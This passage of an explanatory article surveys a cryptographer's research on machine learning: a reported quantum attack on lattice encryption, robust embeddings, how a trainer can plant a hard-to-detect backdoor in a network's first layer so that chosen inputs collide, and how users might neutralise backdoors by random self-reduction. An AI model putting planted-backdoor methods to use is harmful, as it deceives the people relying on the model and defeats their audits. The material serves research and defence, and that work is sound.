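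He told the US broadcaster NPR that the findings were no cause for panic about the encryption that protects systems such as banking. He said the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more", as quoted in *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), an Inquisitr story produced with AI tools.

If anything, the comparison is too mild. The review panel CIRG estimated how much computation the new attack would need against the smallest versions of the two standards, and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. That number is about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The panel also noted that older attacks, already far out of reach, need vastly less computation than the new one.

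The attack still surprised experts because its running time grows slowly with n, the size of each structured block of the lattice. If the number of blocks stays fixed, the running time is about n raised to a multiple of log n. Leaving out the multiple, n = 256 gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, and doubling n to 512 gives only 2⁸¹. If the attack took exponential time, doubling n would double the exponent. The true running time is much higher than 2⁶⁴ because of the factors left out here. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, so the slow growth in n doesn't directly weaken them.

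Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that, if the result is correct, the structured problems behind these standards "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", even though the attack is impractical. This is compatible with Vaikuntanathan's remark, which was about the resources the attack requires. But he was describing the attack as it stood that day, and CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon. The panel recommends continuing the move to the new standards at the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Martin reports that officials worry someone could collect encrypted data today and decrypt it a decade from now, when its exposure might still do damage.

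The panel's statement doesn't independently confirm what he said, because CIRG lists Vaikuntanathan among its members. Shafi Goldwasser isn't neutral either. She co-authored the 2022 paper with him, and they co-founded Duality, which sells homomorphic encryption, a technology built on lattices. Goldwasser (2026) wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would take resources "of astronomical proportions" and does not weaken systems built on unstructured lattices. Still, their assessment matches that of three independent researchers who, according to Inquisitr, told NPR that the attack was completely impractical.

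The episode complicates what Vaikuntanathan had said about the 1970s, because researchers keep attacking the mathematical problems that security proofs rely on. The backdoor theorems also depend on such problems, which raises the question of whether the new attack weakens those theorems. None of these commentators discusses backdoors, so what follows is an inference from the assumptions in the 2022 paper.

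The signature backdoor doesn't depend on structured lattices. It needs some one-way function, so a trainer who distrusted those lattices could use a signature scheme built on something else. The ReLU variant doesn't involve lattices, while the pancake backdoor does, but its security doesn't depend on structured ones.

Even a fast quantum attack on arbitrary lattices would not automatically expose the pancake backdoor. The hardness proof for CLWE shows that an efficient method for solving CLWE would also solve certain lattice problems, but it does not show the converse. If those lattice problems turned out to be easy, the proof would no longer give any reason to believe that CLWE is hard, but the auditor would still need a method for solving it. A practical method would help the bank, which could then look for the stripes in the weights.

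## His talks to cryptographers and students

Vaikuntanathan gave the talk "Cryptography and AI: Challenges and Opportunities" at the 2025 Theory of Cryptography Conference (TCC), according to his project page, MIT CSAIL's *Machine Learning and Cryptography*. One slide describes white-box backdoors as an open question. The last slide lists a winter school on cryptography and AI, which met in Turin in February 2026.

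He had warned security professionals about AI, but he urged cryptographers to work on it. He argued that "Cryptography and Cryptographers have a Role to Play" and listed what they could bring: definitions, adversarial thinking, ways of turning hard problems into useful systems, and proofs by reduction, such as the one linking the pancake backdoor to lattice problems.

Vaikuntanathan also cautioned that the two fields differ. On his slides, he described cryptography as "theory first", adversarial and "maximalistic", and machine learning as empirical, optimistic and pragmatic. A cryptographer wants a system to withstand every efficient attacker, even on inputs the attacker chooses, while a machine learning engineer usually wants good average results on realistic data. He told his audience to expect different models, goals and adversaries, and to look for new hard problems.

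### Robust embeddings

An embedding maps data such as images to vectors and places similar items close together. Vaikuntanathan's example was NeuralHash, a system Apple presented in 2021 that turns a photo on a phone into a short code to compare with a database. An attacker might alter a photo slightly so that its code moves far from the matching entry, or frame someone by making a harmless photo whose code is close to an entry for something else.

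He proposed splitting the job in two. A trained model would map similar items to nearby vectors without compressing them, and a cryptographic method would then compress the vectors. He and his co-authors have worked out only the compression. In *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) use a random projection, which multiplies the input by a matrix A of random Gaussian numbers with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n:

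h(x) = Ax/√m.

Johnson and Lindenstrauss showed that if someone fixes two vectors before drawing the projection matrix A, the projection almost certainly keeps the distance between them nearly the same. But an attacker who already knows A can solve Av = 0, which always has a non-zero solution v because there are more unknowns than equations. Then x and x + v get identical embeddings, however long v is. Keeping A secret helps little, because an attacker can reconstruct a good enough copy from the projection's outputs, as Hardt and Woodruff showed in 2013.

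The one-row matrix (0.83, −1.27) illustrates both the attack and the remedy. It maps the vector (1.27, 0.83) to exactly zero. Requiring whole-number coordinates doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can multiply that vector by 100 and use (127, 83). If the coordinates must also lie between −1 and 1, the best non-zero choice is (1, 1), which maps to −0.44. The proposal therefore allows only inputs on a grid, where every coordinate is a whole number from −b to b. Digital data, such as pixel values, often have this form already.

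The attacker's remaining task is to find two different grid points x and y whose distance shrinks to a small fraction κ of what it was:

‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ κ‖x − y‖.

If b = 1, n = 10,000 and m = 1,000, and constants and logarithmic factors are ignored, a counting argument shows that such pairs exist for κ down to about 3⁻¹⁰, or 1/59,000. The best efficient algorithm in the paper reaches only (1/b)√(m/n), about 0.32. It goes through the columns of A one at a time and gives each a coefficient that keeps the running total short. The new conjecture on Vaikuntanathan's slides is that no efficient algorithm does substantially better, even though pairs with much smaller κ exist.

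The projection can stretch a distance by a factor of at most about √(n/m), here 3.2, whatever the attacker does. If the conjecture holds, the attacker can't shrink a distance below 0.32 of its original length. Dividing 3.2 by 0.32 gives the distortion bound, bn/m = 10. Distance here is the square root of the number of differing bits, so two different strings of 10,000 bits are between 1 and 100 apart, and any bound above 100 would be meaningless. A bound of 10 means that an attacker can't make two strings that differ in 2,500 bits (a distance of 50) look closer than two that differ in fewer than 25 (a distance below 5).

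This is a weak guarantee for practical use. The output has a tenth as many coordinates as the input, but each takes about ten bits after rounding, so by the paper's formula the example saves almost no space. Reducing m to 500 would roughly halve the output and double the distortion bound to 20. For pixel values up to 255, tenfold compression gives a bound of 2,550, so one pair would have to be 2,550 times as far apart as another for the guarantee to distinguish them.

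The conjecture also has limited support. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a class of algorithms resembling their own can't do much better. Assuming that standard lattice problems are hard, they also prove that no efficient algorithm gets far below 1/(b√n), which is 0.01 in the example. If that were the only guarantee, the distortion bound would be about 316, well into the meaningless range. Vaikuntanathan said that "bread-and-butter assumptions (even lattices) do not suffice" and asked whether anyone could break the new assumption.

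### Backdoors in embedding networks

An attacker can also use a gap between what exists and what anyone can find. Vaikuntanathan presented this as "a twist" and credited it to Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa, his co-authors on robust embeddings. Their backdoor is in the random first layer of a deep network. The trainer picks a secret vector z whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, draws each row of the first layer's matrix A at random so that its inner product with z is almost zero, and trains the remaining layers as usual. Because Az is nearly zero, the inputs x and x + z get nearly the same embedding. Without z, finding an equally close pair requires solving the grid problem, at a level of difficulty that the lattice proof does cover.

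The backdoored matrix looks random for a less obvious reason. Some matrices have more vectors z that would work than others, and this procedure draws those matrices too often. But when m is much smaller than n, nearly all random matrices have about the same number of such vectors, so the bias is small. Some bias remains, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that distinguishes backdoored matrices from random ones with nearly all of the small advantage their theorem allows.

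The key holder's guaranteed advantage depends heavily on m, the size of the first layer. Ignoring constants and the effect of later layers, the theorem guarantees that the key holder's collisions are 2^(n/m)/√(nm) times closer than anyone else's. With n = 10,000 and m = 1,000, this factor is 0.3, so the theorem guarantees no advantage. With m = 100, it is about 10²⁷, while a tester's advantage over chance is at most around 10 percent.

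The team tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing. The network's first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's embeddings was right about 89 percent of the time, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models, so the network can still learn something despite its restrictions. The team used the key to alter a picture of an ankle boot, and the altered picture's embedding was closer to the original's than a different ankle boot's was. At this size, though, the formula guarantees a strength of only about 0.02. The demonstration shows that the key works, but not that the backdoor is hidden or that outsiders can't match it.

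A separate test on smaller matrices did compare the key with three ordinary algorithms. The secret vector mapped to a length hundreds of millions of times shorter than anything the algorithms found. A random matrix with nothing planted in it would almost never have such a vector, so a tester with unlimited time could detect the planting. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether an efficient tester could.

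Vaikuntanathan's slides describe the result as semantic collisions between "unrelated images", but the construction gives less control than that suggests. The key adds a fixed pattern to an image, so its holder can't make two existing photos match, which someone would need to do to frame a phone's owner. In the Fashion-MNIST example, the colliding image is the same boot with the pattern added. Bogdanov and colleagues ask whether a trainer could have stronger control.

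A company could also use this trick honestly, to prove later that it trained a model. It would reveal z, and anyone could check the claim by feeding the model the zero vector and z and comparing the outputs. That uses up the secret, but the company could instead give a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker without revealing z.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Vaikuntanathan asked whether a user could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and answered "(Maybe) YES!" He was describing mitigation, which means processing a model or its answers so that any backdoor stops working. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, bases mitigation on random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s. The user answers one question by asking random questions related to it.

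In *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT, Vafa (2026) explained this with a faulty calculator. If you need 595 + 1431 but fear that the calculator gets that sum wrong, you can pick a random number r, compute (595 + r) + (1431 − r), and repeat with new values of r. The most common answer is almost certainly right, because whoever rigged the calculator couldn't know which r you would pick.

Now suppose that a bank buys a model that outputs a credit score, and that the correct score is a linear function of the applicant's data. The model is accurate on 99 percent of random inputs, but the startup may have corrupted its answer for one applicant, x*. The bank can proceed as follows:

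1. Draw a random line through x* and choose two points on it, both on the same side of x*, so that each point taken alone is distributed like an ordinary random input.
2. Ask the model to score both points.
3. Extend the straight line through the two scores back to x*.
4. Repeat with new lines and take the median result.

If the points are 8 and 10 units from x* and score 34 and 40, the score rises by 3 per unit, so the score at x* should be 34 − 8 × 3 = 10. The bank never queries the model at x*. Each pair contains a bad answer at most 2 percent of the time. With 25 pairs, the median can be wrong only if at least 13 pairs contain a bad answer. The probability of that is below one in 10¹⁵.

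The points must follow the right distribution. Nearly all the volume of a ball with many dimensions is close to the surface, so choosing points evenly along the line would pick far too many near the center. The startup could corrupt that whole central region and hardly change the model's average accuracy.

Small errors are harder to avoid. In the example, if the model gives 34.1 and 39.9, each answer is off by 0.1 but the result is off by 0.9. With n measurements per applicant, the basic method magnifies errors by a factor proportional to n. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this growth to about n^0.9 if any noise in the true scores is harmless. In return, the number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the bank needs no labelled examples. Learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n.

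The paper extends the method to polynomials, where the error can grow by n raised to a multiple of the degree. It proves that a defender who can only query the model cannot avoid this kind of growth. The paper also covers some yes-or-no functions of random bits, including shallow decision trees. For these, the defender builds a complete new model by querying the old one to find which simple patterns of input bits matter, then estimating each pattern's weight from clean data.

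Random self-reduction protects against an attack that averaging over nearby inputs can't stop. A startup that wants to harm one applicant can corrupt every input around that applicant's record, making the average wrong too. Random self-reduction queries points all over the input space, and a startup that corrupted many of them would fail an ordinary accuracy test.

The guarantee needs no security assumption about the model, but it relies on strong assumptions about the data. The true answers must be close to a function of a suitable kind, and the inputs must follow a known distribution, such as uniformly random points in a convex region. Real loan applications aren't distributed like that. People also tend to use deep networks for problems where they know no simple formula for the answer. For example, nobody has a rule for working out what one photo shows from the labels of random other photos.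 If the true answers do follow a linear function, a bank with enough clean records could fit its own model and wouldn't need the startup's.

Vaikuntanathan gave one hint that the idea might apply more widely. Researchers had found that a language model's probabilities for what follows one prompt are close to a weighted combination of its probabilities after unrelated prompts, even nonsensical ones. That could let a user reconstruct an answer from prompts an attacker had not prepared for. Vaikuntanathan posed this as a question on his slide, and in April 2026 Vafa still listed as an open question whether natural language is self-reducible "in any meaningful sense".

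### Alignment and the MIT course

The TCC talk also covered alignment, the problem of making a model's goals match people's. After surveying ways to get around existing safeguards, Vaikuntanathan said that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment!" In *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*, Gluch reports a theoretical result that black-box filters of harmful content can't achieve alignment on their own.

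Vaikuntanathan puts definitions first on his list of what cryptographers can offer, but he had no definition of alignment to propose. The opening lecture of *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, an MIT course he taught with Shafi Goldwasser in spring 2026, explains part of the difficulty. A definition of "doing what humans want" would have to remain stable when a system optimizes for it, and keep working as systems become more capable.

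His last topic at TCC was trapdoored matrices, which look random to any efficient algorithm. Anyone who knows the secret shortcut for such a matrix can multiply it by a vector in nearly linear time, while the ordinary method takes about n² steps for an n-by-n matrix. Using these matrices in place of random ones could speed up algorithms without weakening the algorithms' guarantees, although the version for real numbers depends on an unproved conjecture.

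The course brought the same message to students. The MIT course page says that cryptography offers "a playbook for building trust on untrusted platforms", and his project page describes his research the same way. The course applied this playbook to watermarking, verification, robustness, alignment and privacy. The opening lecture suggested responding to an impossibility proof by weakening the definition of security, weakening the adversary, or finding new assumptions. His own research follows this advice. His work on mitigation drops the goal of detecting the backdoor, and his work on robust embeddings relies on a new assumption.

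Students also got a more careful account of backdoors than his podcast listeners had. The opening slides separate the black-box result from the white-box ones, which they limit to "restricted models". In the April guest lecture, Vafa warned that cryptographic proofs of honest training are still far too inefficient for large models. One suggestion in the opening lecture for the final project, worth 45 percent of the grade, was to plant backdoors to test the detectors in a challenge called TrojAI.

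In July 2026 Vaikuntanathan gave two talks in India. At IIT Madras, where he earned his first degree, he chose to present constructive results. The abstract of Vaikuntanathan (2026), *What can Cryptography do for Machine Learning?*, lists robust embeddings and trapdoored matrices and doesn't mention backdoors.

A week later he spoke at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences (ICTS) in Bengaluru. In the abstract, Vaikuntanathan (2026) credits cryptography with definitions for "seemingly nebulous ideas such as security, privacy, fairness, and knowledge", and with methods that let a party with little computing power achieve its goals despite a much more powerful adversary. Mitigation is one such method when its assumptions hold, because it lets the bank correct a model it could not have trained itself.
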